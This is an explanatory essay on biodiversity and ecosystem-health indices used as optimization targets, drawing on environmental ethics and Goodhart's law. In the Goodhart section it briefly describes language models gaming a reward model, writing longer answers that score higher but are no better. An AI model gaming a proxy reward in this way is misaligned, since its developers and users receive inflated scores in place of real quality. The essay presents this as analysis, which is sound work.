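# Biodiversity and ecosystem health indices as goals for an optimizer

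## Measures of nature and the task of an optimizer

A biodiversity index is a number, computed from observations or models, that summarizes the state of living nature in a place. Ecologists, governments and companies use such indices to track changes in wildlife and report on their commitments. They can also use an index to choose among the available plans by taking the one with the highest score. An index used this way is an objective, and the person, institution or program that searches for the highest score is an optimizer. The effect of this search on nature depends partly on what the index leaves out and partly on how capable the optimizer is.

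For a planning exercise in *Beyond Expected Value*, Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) trained several computer programs to choose which areas of the seas around New Zealand to protect. Each program could protect 17,000 map cells and had to lower the extinction risk of 583 species, as projected by a model of where each species finds suitable habitat. With no protection, the model put 102 of the species in the three threatened categories of the Red List, the international inventory of extinction risk. One program's plan cut that number to 11 and another's to 15. Both plans left five species in the worst of the three categories and none in the next worst. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between 11 and 15 means little, but the two maps of protected cells differed by 48%.

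Quintero Ossa and colleagues think the programs agree on the small area of habitat that the most endangered species need, because that habitat dominates the reward, but differ over the much larger area that matters to species at lower risk. A minister choosing between the two maps would have almost no basis for the choice in their scores. The maps might still differ in ways that matter to people, such as whose fishing grounds fall inside a reserve.

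### What an index summarizes

A species is a kind of organism, such as the blue whale. Biologists disagree about how to distinguish one species from another. *The ethical foundations of biodiversity metrics* (Nobles, 2025) lists the ability to reproduce, shared descent and bodily form among the criteria they use. A population consists of the members of one species that live in one area, so a species can lose most of its populations and still exist. An ecosystem, such as a peat bog or a coral reef, consists of the organisms in a place, their physical surroundings, and the flow of energy and materials among them.

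Biodiversity is variety at all these levels and in genes. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity defines it as the variability among living organisms, including diversity within species, between species and of ecosystems. This definition has worked well enough for governments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* reports that academics have no consensus on how to define biodiversity or why it is valuable.

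*Global Metrics for Terrestrial Biodiversity* (Burgess, Ali and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several steps in measuring nature. Data are structured records, such as counts of birds or satellite images. A metric is a standard way of turning data into a quantity. An indicator is a measure that tells users something they want to know, such as progress toward a target. An index places quantities on a scale for comparison, often after combining several of them. In practice, few people keep to these distinctions. "Index" and "indicator" are nearly interchangeable, and *Overcoming limitations in selection guidelines for state-of-nature metrics in corporate assessments* (Sanchez-Ortiz, Stimpson and colleagues) found that frameworks for company reporting differ even on the meaning of "metric".

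### Observing, reporting and optimizing

The best-known index used to observe the state of nature is the Living Planet Index, an average of changes in monitored populations of wild vertebrates. *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), from the conservation organization WWF, states that the index fell by 73% between 1970 and 2022, although about half of the populations behind it are stable or increasing. WWF presents this figure alongside an index of extinction risk, an index of intactness and the record of documented extinctions, and all four indicate decline. Their agreement gives some confidence in the result because they measure different aspects of nature. If someone set out to improve just one of these measures, the other three might not improve with it.

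Under the Kunming-Montreal framework, the 2022 UN agreement with 23 biodiversity targets for 2030, governments set national targets and report on their own progress, so they have a stake in the results. The first global assessment came out in October 2026. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026), nearly 90% of the convention's 196 parties had set national targets and over 70% had submitted reports, but fewer than half of the national targets that the parties assessed were on track. Governments were therefore willing to report bad news about themselves despite their stake in the results.

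Companies have more freedom to choose their measures. More than 600 organizations have adopted the guidelines of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures, a voluntary scheme for reporting on business and nature. Sanchez-Ortiz and colleagues warn that the guidance on choosing a measure is so loose that a firm can pick whichever one shows a favorable trend. Standard-setters are trying to narrow that choice. The Nature Positive Initiative, a coalition that promotes common measures, has settled on four things for companies to measure: the extent of ecosystems, their condition, species' population sizes and species' extinction risk. New indicators of the state of nature were also among the initiatives at the UN conference in Yerevan that ended on October 31, 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate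 global action for nature* (2026).

Optimization begins when people use a score to choose what to do. Biodiversity Net Gain, a rule in English law, is an everyday example. The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* explains that a developer who destroys habitat must restore, create or buy credits for habitat of ten percent greater value, based on the habitat's type, size and condition. A developer who wants to keep costs down therefore has every reason to look for the cheapest combination of habitats that reaches the required total, and that choice determines what is planted and where.

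In this scheme, habitat is a measurable proxy for wildlife, which is what people care about. Proxies are unavoidable, and most are chosen because they track the real thing tolerably well. They tend to stop tracking it once people aim at them, which is known as Goodhart's law. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by their number of papers and gets more papers of lower quality.

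A single measure can serve all these uses. The Red List began in 1964 as an inventory. Governments later adopted an index built from it as a headline indicator of the Kunming-Montreal framework, and the New Zealand programs used Red List categories to choose their reserves.

### Five families of measures

Burgess and colleagues collected 573 metrics for their review and sorted them by whether each describes the state of nature, the pressures on it, people's responses, or the benefits people receive. Sorting them by what raises the score is more useful for asking what an optimizer would do.

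| Family | Example | What the number records |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of variety | Species richness | How many species live in a place |
| Distance from a reference state | Biodiversity Intactness Index | How much of the original community of species remains |
| Abundance | Living Planet Index | How the size of monitored populations has changed on average |
| Extinction risk | Red List Index | How close a group of species is, overall, to dying out |
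| Money value | Natural capital accounts | What ecosystems are worth as assets that yield benefits |

Counts of variety are the simplest of these measures and the most common in conservation science. Fletcher (2025) argues in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* that species richness is a poor guide to policy, partly because it counts species without regard to which ones they are. Some measures in this family count evolutionary history instead, so a species with no close relatives adds more than one with many.

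Measures of distance need a baseline. The intactness index and a similar measure, mean species abundance, compare the species at a site with those at a control site, as Stimpson, Bull and Milner-Gulland describe. The baseline might be the year 1970, the time before humans arrived or the year when satellite records begin, and the same forest can look healthy or ruined depending on which is used. The families of measures also overlap. Burgess and colleagues class the Living Planet Index as a measure of intactness, since it too compares the present with a starting point.

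Extinction risk is the measure with the strongest institutional support. The Red List covers more than 150,000 species, of which 42,100 are listed as threatened. Its index changes only when a species improves or deteriorates enough to change category. It excludes category changes that result from better knowledge or a revised classification.

Unlike the other measures, money value measures what nature does for people. WWF estimates that about $58 trillion of global output in 2023, or half the total, depended in some way on nature. That figure is the size of the dependent industries, not a price for the ecosystems themselves. Very few global measures of nature's benefits track changes over time, and the short core set that Burgess and colleagues recommend to governments and companies includes only one measure of benefits, the flow of carbon into and out of living matter.

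Climate policy has something close to a single metric, but Burgess and colleagues write that scientists often consider one indefensible for biodiversity. Genes, species and ecosystems follow different trends in different places. People may value nature for its uses or for its own sake, and they may give priority to what is rare or treat everything alike. Burgess and colleagues therefore don't call any one choice of metric right. An observer can track several metrics at once, but an optimizer has to rank any two plans, so someone must decide how much extra extinction risk a given gain in abundance is worth, or else set a limit on one and optimize the other. Composite indices build this tradeoff into their formulas, and critics complain that the weights are subjective and that a change in the total is hard to trace to its cause.

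### Three links that can break

The figures an optimizer receives are three steps removed from what people value. People express a value as a concept, measure the concept with an index, and calculate the index from recorded data. In the New Zealand exercise, the value might be a living sea for later generations. The concept is the survival of species, the index is the number of species in each Red List category, and the data are maps of suitable habitat.

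The link from value to concept fails when the concept omits part of what people care about. "Biodiversity" means variety, and Nobles observes that a loss of variety gives no one a reason to act without a moral premise. Conservationists also prefer wild populations to domesticated ones, native species to introduced ones, and animals in their habitat to animals in zoos. An optimizer could therefore maximize variety perfectly and still produce a result that would appall someone who loves wilderness.

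An index can also fail to capture the concept it stands for. Ecologists cannot measure all of biodiversity, so they use surrogates, most often species richness. Nobles argues that if richness were the important part, nobody should object to raising it by releasing exotic species or by breeding new ones through genetic modification. Many environmentalists would object strongly. The English habitat score has a milder version of the problem, since a meadow can earn its units whether or not the butterflies come back. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Building for nature* therefore calls for species monitoring in addition to the score.

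The records behind these measures also contain errors and gaps. Two assessors can judge the condition of the same English field differently. *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons* used simulations to show that this variability introduces bias even where the true condition of the habitat has not changed, and an online test of 155 ecologists found them better at judging habitats in poor condition. Gaps are a larger concern at global scale. The main international database of sightings and specimens held 2.97 billion records in July 2024, but Burgess and colleagues show that these are concentrated in Europe and North America, with few from the interior of much of the global south. Fungi and invertebrates are poorly covered almost everywhere. For New Zealand, the counts of threatened species are projections under one climate scenario, and the difference between the plans is not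 based on a survey of the sea.

Repairing one link does not repair the others. Better surveys, for example, would identify the species in a bay more accurately, but would not determine whether the number of species is the right measure.

### How hard the optimizer searches

None of this matters much if the optimizer is weak. Suppose a park authority asks five ecologists for a plan each and takes the one with the highest score. All five plans will be sensible because ecologists drew them up, so at worst a flaw in the index leads the authority to choose the least good of five decent plans. A program that searches millions of combinations has no such filter, and its best-scoring plan may be one that no ecologist would have thought of. That plan could be brilliant, or it could exploit something the index leaves out. Optimization pressure is the usual term for how widely and how hard an optimizer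 searches.

In the New Zealand work, a program that protected cells in blocks of 1,000 produced a plan that left 27 species threatened. Quintero Ossa and colleagues retrained it to choose 50 cells at a time, with the same total budget and learning method, and the number fell to 11. They had earlier credited most of this kind of gain to a newer learning algorithm, but the rerun showed that it came from choosing fewer cells at a time. This is an improvement within the model, but whether it would benefit real fish depends on the three links.

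Today's optimizers differ greatly in strength. Environment ministries have legal powers that no program has, but they search slowly and have no authority over other ministries. The Convention on Biological Diversity lists business, consumption, harmful incentives and finance among the targets furthest behind, and all of these need action from other parts of government. Companies search harder where money depends on the score. A single developer may look at only a few sites, but thousands of developers and landowners under the same rule explore many ways of satisfying it. Countries including Sweden, Oman and Singapore are adapting the English score for their own use.

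Planning software searches more widely than either, but only within a narrow set of actions. Marxan and Zonation, two established tools, take a fixed snapshot of the data and compute one allocation of protected land or sea. The New Zealand programs are of a newer type that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to choose sites to protect one batch at a time. All of these programs output a map. Quintero Ossa and colleagues intend theirs to inform people, who still have to deal with the law, politics and the objections of those affected before they can create a reserve.

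An AI agent could carry out a conservation plan as well as map it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to select and carry out actions toward a goal, with the results of each action informing the next decision. Conservation proposals have so far been more cautious. *Large Language Models for Marine Protected Area Design and Management Planning* (Sims, Maina and Tuda, 2026) argues for a conceptual framework that places language models inside decision-support systems, where they would bring together scattered expertise, data and tools for planners with few resources. An agent that could also commission surveys, buy land or file planning applications would have far more ways to raise a score than a program that can only select cells on a map.

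## What environmental ethics values in nature

Whether a high-scoring plan for nature is also a good plan depends on why nature is worth protecting, which is a question for environmental ethics. This branch of philosophy became a distinct field in the early 1970s (Attfield 2008, *The Ethics of the Environment*). Philosophers still disagree about which things have value for their own sake and which are only a means to something else. Some think only people have value for their own sake, while others include every animal that can feel, every living thing, or whole ecosystems. An optimizer that perfectly served one of these four views could produce results that people who hold the other three find appalling.

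### Nature for the sake of people

Anthropocentrism, the human-centred view, treats nature as valuable because of what it does for people. Bryan Norton, in a 1984 essay that Attfield reprints, distinguished felt preferences, which are whatever people happen to want, from considered preferences, which people would hold after careful thought and which are consistent with a defensible view of the world. A farmer may want to drain a marsh and still conclude on reflection that a decent person would leave it alone. Norton's position, which he called weak anthropocentrism, lets people criticize thoughtless wants without having to show that a marsh matters for its own sake.

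The main human-centred argument for variety rests on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back to conservation writing of the 1970s, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can predict which species will turn out to be useful to people.
2. People alive today owe it to later generations to leave their options open.
3. Extinction closes an option for good.
4. So people should keep as wide a variety of species as they reasonably can.

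The value behind this argument is usually called option value. In 1980 the International Union for Conservation of Nature described preserving variety as both an investment in possible future drugs and crops and a form of insurance against the collapse of the natural systems that keep people alive. Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an airplane wing, since nobody knows how many can pop out before the wing fails.

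In *What's So Good About Biodiversity?* (2012), Donald Maier objected that economists attach option value to a particular resource, and that calculating it requires estimates of supply, risk aversion and willingness to pay that nobody had provided. He later added that a future benefit creates no obligation now. The biologist Daniel Faith replied that variety is already a benefit, just as fire insurance is worth having in a year without a fire. His reply seems right, but it doesn't quantify the benefit.

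Human-centred arguments also permit replacing many ecosystems with more useful ones. In *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, Newman asks whether people should convert one type of ecosystem into another that benefits them more. He thinks most ecologists would refuse, and usefulness alone doesn't explain why.

### The last man

The best-known argument against anthropocentrism comes from a 1973 paper by Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan). He asked readers to imagine the last survivor of a worldwide collapse, who sets about killing every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if need be. A principle Routley thought basic to Western ethics permits this, because it lets people do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. Routley judged the man's conduct wrong, and so rejected the principle.

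A second version has many last people, who know that radiation has made them infertile. They exterminate the wild animals and turn the forests into quarries and plantations, perhaps just to keep everyone employed. In a third, the last man is an industrialist with automated factories. He makes cars from recyclable materials, sells them to a dummy buyer and scraps them immediately to raise gross world product. He is optimizing a bad index, because it rises even though nobody drives the cars.

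*The Last Man* (Lamb 2018) shows that the example works only as a counterexample: if the man acts wrongly, the principle is false. It doesn't establish that trees have rights, or even that living things have value for their own sake. It does rule out explaining the wrong by the loss to other people, because no human being will be around to miss what he destroys. John Passmore and Thomas Hill therefore located the wrong in the man himself, who falls short of a human ideal. Attfield reports the usual reply, that something must make vandalism wrong in the first place. The reply has some force, but the example can't identify that something. The man kills feeling animals, unfeeling plants and entire ecosystems together, so each rival camp can cite the example in support of its own view.

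Lamb points to a forerunner of the intuition in G. E. Moore, who in 1903 thought it better for a beautiful world to exist than a heap of filth, even if no one would ever see either. Moore later changed his mind and held that nothing is good unless it includes some conscious experience, which is also a reason to be careful with the intuition.

Routley also objected to planners ranking outcomes by adding up preferences. If everyone whose preferences count detests dingoes because of false beliefs about how dingoes behave, the ranking will favor a world without dingoes. Using Norton's considered preferences would correct for the false beliefs, but it would still give no weight to a species that well-informed people don't care about.

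### Animals that can suffer

Sentientism gives moral weight to every being capable of conscious experience. Peter Singer, its most famous defender, starts from the premise that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy its life. A stone has no interests, so nobody can wrong it by kicking it. Singer also holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, so an animal's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a person. Newman is skeptical about giving moral weight to ecosystems but finds it fairly easy to accept for animals, because many of them share the features that philosophers usually cite to explain why humans matter.

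Sentientism runs into trouble with things that cannot feel. Donald Scherer imagined three planets called Lifeless, Flora and Fauna. Destroying Lifeless seems no great wrong in itself, but he thought most people would object to destroying Flora, whose organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce without feeling anything. A sentientist has no direct reason to object. Sentientism also gives no extra weight to rarity. A goat in a herd of thousands counts for as much as one of the last members of a vanishing species, and the rare plants that the goats eat count for nothing in themselves.

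Jamieson answered in *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic* (1998) that all value may depend on sentient beings, but that those beings can value a forest for its own sake, as they do a work of art. Sentient animals also need habitat. This brings sentientism closer to ordinary conservation, though the forest's value still depends on someone caring about it or living in it. The argument also doesn't justify the suffering that hunger, parasites and predators cause wild animals.

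### Everything alive

Paul Taylor went further than Singer and dropped the requirement of feeling. He called each organism a teleological centre of life, meaning a system whose parts and behavior all work toward keeping it alive and letting it reproduce. An oak has no opinion about drought, but drought is still bad for it. The theory in Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, known as biocentrism, can be put in four steps:

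1. Every organism has a good of its own, which others can promote or damage.
2. Humans are one species in a web of mutually dependent life, and nothing shows them to be inherently superior to the rest.
3. Someone who sees the world this way has reason to regard every organism as having worth in itself, and the same worth.
4. So people owe respect to each wild living thing.

Taylor thought the outlook in the second step makes respect for nature a fitting attitude, much as seeing persons as equals makes respect for persons fitting. He did not present this argument as a strict proof.

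Gene Spitler objected that Taylor's view makes killing a wildflower as bad as killing a human being. Taylor (1983), in *In Defense of Biocentrism*, rejected that reading, and his 1986 book set out rules for conflicts, including a right of self-defense and a rule that basic interests outweigh trivial ones. The rules specify when people may kill a plant but don't reduce the plant's worth, so they are unlikely to persuade someone who finds it incredible that plants and humans have equal worth. Other critics pointed out that a guided missile also pursues a goal without feeling anything. Taylor answered that a machine's goals come from the people who built it, while an organism's good is its own.

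Biocentrism values individual organisms. According to the course notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, Taylor thought this focus on individuals follows from valuing life, since organisms are alive but species and ecosystems are not. An optimizer that gave every organism one point could easily reach an absurd result, because bacteria would dominate the total and the best plan might be to grow as many of them as possible. Taylor would have rejected this sum, because he thought of morality as a set of duties to each organism, not as a total to maximize.

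### Living communities

Ecocentrism gives value to wholes. Its founding text is a 1949 essay by the American forester Aldo Leopold, who judged an act right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong when it tends otherwise. By the biotic community he meant soils, waters, plants and animals together. Callicott, in *The Land Ethic*, finds the philosophical basis for this in Leopold's account of how ethics developed, which gives an argument of this shape:

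1. People's moral concern has grown as they have come to see themselves as members of larger communities, from the clan to the nation to humanity.
2. Ecology shows that people are also members of a biotic community.
3. So moral concern should now extend to that community, including the community as a whole.

The first step describes history, and a description alone doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. Holmes Rolston addressed this problem in a 1975 essay that Attfield reprints. He observed that the laws of health give a person reason to eat well only if that person ought not to harm himself. Similarly, ecology may give people reason to look after ecosystems only because they need them, which would make the ethic human-centred. Rolston looked for a stronger duty that arises from recognizing the ecosystem as a whole. Attfield isn't convinced that the facts of ecology imply such a duty,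 and adds that it is unclear what makes something a single ecosystem.

The most damaging objection to the land ethic is that it would sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. Tom Regan raised this objection in 1983 and called the view "environmental fascism". In the version that J. Baird Callicott published in 1980, as Peped's *Extract 1* (2011) explains, only the biotic community has value in itself, and its members have value according to what they contribute. On this view, if deer overgraze a forest, people ought to shoot some of them. The same reasoning would apply to humans, who belong to the same community and do far more damage than deer.

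Callicott replied that the land ethic adds to older duties and doesn't replace them. The course notes *J. Baird Callicott* give his comparison to citizens, who owe duties to their country but still owe duties to their families. He proposed that when duties conflict, those to older and more intimate communities come first, but stronger interests can override weaker ones. In his example from the Pacific Northwest, loggers belong to the closer community, but their interest in their jobs is weaker than the interest in saving an ancient forest, since they can be compensated for lost income. By 1998 Callicott had repudiated many of his 1980 paper's conclusions.

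Critics doubt that anyone can rank communities in the way the first rule requires. *Inherit the Wasteland*, a later paper on the fascism charge, describes the choice critics think Callicott's successors face. They can amend the theory until it no longer puts the whole first, or accept that the whole can override important human interests. Callicott's answer is still reasonable for a person, since most people manage several loyalties at once. But it offers no protection if an optimizer's only goal is an index of ecosystem health. The objective would omit the older duties that were supposed to restrain the land ethic, and Regan's charge would apply in full.

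### Whether ecosystems can bind everyone

Ecologists often say that ecosystems have intrinsic value, as 33 of them did in the 2024 Conguillío Statement. Newman, also an ecologist, asks what this claim could mean. In a weak sense, it means that some people value ecosystems for their own sake. This is clearly true, but in this sense, someone who destroys a forest wrongs the people who love it. In a strong sense, the forest's value is a fact about the world that gives everyone a duty, including people who care nothing for forests. Conservationists need the strong sense if they want to overrule such people.

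Newman considers two ways to defend the claim that ecosystems have intrinsic value, and thinks both fall short. Defenders can argue that ecosystems have whatever makes humans valuable, such as feelings, interests or a welfare. But an ecosystem has no point of view. A lake can cycle its nutrients well or badly without anything being good for the lake, just as an engine can run well or badly without anything being good for the engine. Alternatively, defenders can give ecosystems a separate kind of value, based on their integrity or complexity. They must then explain what happens when the two kinds of value conflict. In Newman's example, the managers of a rainforest reserve forbid clearing and restrict hunting by the Indigenous community that lives there. If the forest and the community both have intrinsic value, that alone doesn't settle what the managers should do.

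In his first argument, he grants that integrity could in principle create duties independent of welfare, and reasonably asks how. His second argument is weaker, because liberty and welfare also conflict, and few people conclude that either is unreal. It has more force against an optimizer, which can't leave such conflicts unresolved as people do.

A planner doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end. Many people care about living ecosystems for their own sake, and even in the weak sense, that is a reason to check whether destroying those ecosystems would raise an index's score.

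### Faked nature

None of the four positions directly settles whether a forest's origin matters. Elliot's *Faking Nature* begins with a company that wants to strip coastal dunes to mine rutile, a titanium ore. All sides agree that the dunes are valuable in themselves. The company promises to restore them afterward, so it argues that the loss is only temporary. Elliot calls this the restoration thesis. Biodiversity Net Gain, the English rule that lets developers make up for habitat they destroy, relies on a version of it.

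Elliot assumes that the company can copy the dunes perfectly. He concedes that a perfect copy would make good the loss if the dunes were valuable only for their variety of species or their rare plants, but argues that their history also matters, and no copy can have that. If someone promised him a Vermeer for his birthday and gave him an exact replica of one that no longer exists, he would have reason to be disappointed, although no expert could see the difference. He also describes John, a wilderness lover who is first wired to a machine that simulates a hike, then led blindfolded into a plastic forest, and finally taken to a real forest that people have replanted on a strip mine. Each experience is better than the one before, but John still gets less than he wanted, whether or not he ever finds out.

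Elliot argues that mining and replanting break a place's continuity with its past, while a park boundary protects it. This is his reply to the objection that every national park is a kind of artefact, because wilderness now survives only because governments draw boundaries around it. He accepts that some natural things, such as disease, are bad, and that enriching a barren landscape may improve it. He treats a place's origin as one value among several, so the mine might still be justified.

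Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forgery and distinguishes restoration that serves as an excuse for new damage from restoration that repairs old damage. This correction is useful because the dune company is using restoration as an excuse, while volunteers who replant a ruined hillside aren't deceiving anyone. According to *"Faking nature" revisited*, Eric Katz took the opposite view in 1992, arguing that a restored landscape cannot have the original value at all. Conservationists' preference for wild populations fits Elliot's view better than Light's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservation Biology* (2016) gives the example of wild and hatchery salmon.

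If Elliot is even partly right, an index computed from a survey of the present leaves out part of the original dunes' value. The dunes and the perfect copy differ only in their past, so the index will give them the same score.

### Five tests for an index

These disputes suggest five questions to ask of any index. Does a high score require:

1. **The good of individual organisms?** This is Taylor's concern. Plants and animals must be able to live well as the kinds of things they are.
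2. **The absence of suffering?** This is Singer's. It covers only beings that can feel, and it counts the pain that nature causes as well as the pain that people cause.
3. **Working ecological wholes?** This comes from Leopold and Callicott. The species must live together and sustain the processes, such as pollination and decay, that keep an ecosystem going.
4. **Natural origin and history?** This is Elliot's. The place must have an unbroken connection with its past.
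5. **Benefits and options for people?** This is the human-centred concern, and it includes people not yet born.

An index passes a test only if its score cannot be high when the thing being tested for is missing. A correlation between the two isn't enough, because a strong optimizer may find an exception.

If an index counts the species that still exist, a world with no further extinctions would score perfectly, even if all the animals lived in zoos and aquariums, the larger plants grew in botanical gardens, and everything else was stored as seeds, spores and frozen cells in gene banks. Farms, cities and solar panels could cover the rest of the land.

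This world has no working ecosystems and no wild places, which shows that the index fails the third and fourth tests. The animals and seeds descend from wild ancestors, but people now choose which of them breed, as in a salmon hatchery. For people the results are mixed. A chemist looking for a new drug might find a well-catalogued freezer more useful than a jungle, so the investment side of option value does well. The insurance side does badly unless technology can replace what ecosystems once did, and people who love wild country have lost it.

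Animals may well suffer less in good zoos than in the wild, since they have vets and no predators. But the index fails this test too, because cramped cages would keep just as many species alive. The good of individual organisms is harder to judge. A well-fed tiger in a large enclosure is healthy but never hunts, and Taylor wanted people to leave wild creatures free to live in their own way. A frozen seed is neither flourishing nor being harmed.

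The reverse case is a planet that people have abandoned, where wolves hunt deer through forests that were never cleared. It has working ecosystems and an unbroken history, but also a great deal of pain and no people to benefit from it. Leopold would surely have picked this planet over the zoos. A strict sentientist might pick the zoos, even if the two of them agreed on every fact about both worlds.

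## Goodhart's law and how a proxy fails under optimization

A count of surviving species could reach its maximum in a world where species survive only in zoos and gene banks. Few optimizers get near that limit. Goodhart's law concerns what happens on the way there, as pushing the score upward weakens its link to the value it is meant to measure.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist and Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, described the problem in Sydney in 1975, when governments were trying to control the economy with targets for the money supply. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, any measure of money they chose soon lost its relationship to incomes and inflation. McIntyre (2000) explains that this was partly because banks could easily invent new types of financial assets. In his own version of the law, Goodhart expected statistical regularities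 to collapse once someone used them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. The ecologist Adrian Newton later applied the law to the Red List.

The popular wording is too broad, since many targets work, and it doesn't explain why the others fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The ecological examples below are invented.

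### Four mechanisms

Suppose a land trust sends a volunteer to count butterflies in a hundred meadows, one visit each, and buys the meadow with the highest count. That meadow is probably good, but the volunteer probably also visited it on a warm, still afternoon, when more butterflies fly. Selecting the highest score on any imperfect measure also selects for errors that raise the score, so the winner tends to be worse than its score suggests. This effect is called regressional Goodhart.

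Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range where anyone has seen the proxy work. Ecologists might survey managed woods and find more beetle species wherever there is more dead wood. A program told to maximize dead wood would kill every tree. The beetles would do well for some years, until the dead wood rotted away and no living trees remained to replace it. Sometimes the proxy fails because it relies on a formula that was only a rough fit, such as a straight line drawn through a short piece of a curve. In other cases the system changes beyond some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates regressional error as the easiest kind to deal with, because ordinary statistics can correct for it, while the sudden change in the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

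Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. If otters live mostly in clean rivers, a count of otters is a fair proxy for clean water. But an agency that breeds otters and releases them into a dirty river raises the count and leaves the water dirty. The count is still a fair guide for choosing a river to swim in if no one has released otters to raise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program that learns to score answers may reward length, and a model trained on those scores then writes longer answers that are no better.

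Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. If a government pays landowners for each rare orchid that an inspector finds, some of them will dig up orchids elsewhere and replant them where the inspector walks, or falsify the records. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Adversarial Goodhart can also happen without such payments. A consultant who knows how an agency ranks sites can put forward only the high-scoring sites that a client wants to sell, and the agency will then select them by its own ranking.

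*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the original law wasn't about regressional error. Both complaints are fair, since Goodhart's banks were reacting to a policy, not producing random noise. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. More visits to the meadows would fix most of the butterfly problem, but counting otters more often would not make the river cleaner.

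### Searching more widely when errors are ordinary

The regressional case has simple mathematics. Let V be the true value of a plan, e the error in its score, and M = V + e the score itself. Suppose V and e are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimizer that sees only M picks the plan with the highest score. On average it gets the following:

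| Plans searched | Score of the winner (M) | True value of the winner (V) | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

V and e have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of a high score. In general, the expected value of a plan with score M is M × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)), where Var is variance. The wider search nearly doubles both the value and the gap between score and value, which grows from 1.8 to 3.4. An optimizer that wants the best plan should therefore keep searching, and a buyer who knows the formula can avoid disappointment by halving the score.

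The correction can also change which plan ranks first. A meadow with a high count from one visit may deserve to rank below one with a slightly lower average from ten visits, because a single count is more affected by chance.

### Errors with heavy tails

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that a search will almost never find one. Other errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but still common enough for a search to find. For example, a recorder might type 4,000 birds instead of 40. The highest count in a million records is probably a typing mistake of this kind.

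The shape of the tail matters because it determines how much a plan's real merit helps it win. Take one plan worth 1 and another worth 0, and ask how many times likelier the better plan is to beat a given score:

| Score to beat | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | about 108,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

Here the normal error has standard deviation 1, the exponential error has mean 1, and the power-law error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. As the bar rises, merit contributes more and more to a passing score if the error is normal, a constant amount if it is exponential, and almost nothing if it follows a power law.

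In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how its error is distributed. Suppose the true value V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential, the expected value of the selected plans rises and then stays flat, so further search is useless. They call this weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law, the expected value rises, then falls sharply to what a random choice would give. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower value, which they call strong Goodhart. With thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and value, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

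These figures would rule out most uses of most indices, but they assume that a plan's value has a ceiling. If a few plans are far better than the rest, and value has a heavier tail than the index's error, a very high score is strong evidence of a very good plan.

Outcomes can be much worse if the error depends on the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst plans have the heaviest-tailed errors and the expected value of the selected plan falls without limit. A habitat model might behave somewhat like this if ecologists calibrated it on healthy reefs and it gave erratic readings for badly damaged ones.

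Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study how dependence between value and error changes the result. If both are normally distributed, correlated or not, and value varies more than error, the score becomes less informative about value among the highest scores, but value keeps rising. They call this case benign. Their formula requires a weaker condition, only that value and score are positively correlated before optimization. In their other case, value has a light tail, and error has a heavy tail and tends to be large where value is small. Harder optimization then drives the expected value to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the damage doesn't depend only on how heavy that tail is.

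El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user, whose tastes shift toward whatever the program has already shown. The measure used to choose the program underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, which many ecologists would consider strong. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while another version had a true score of 56,539.

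Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that strong failure is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on how hard their systems optimize. Calling strong failure the default goes beyond the theorems, which depend on tails that Majka and El-Mhamdi say researchers still need to study in real applications. Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is harder to dismiss, because the errors that matter most are rare and a trial on a few hundred plans may not contain any.

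### What the objective leaves out

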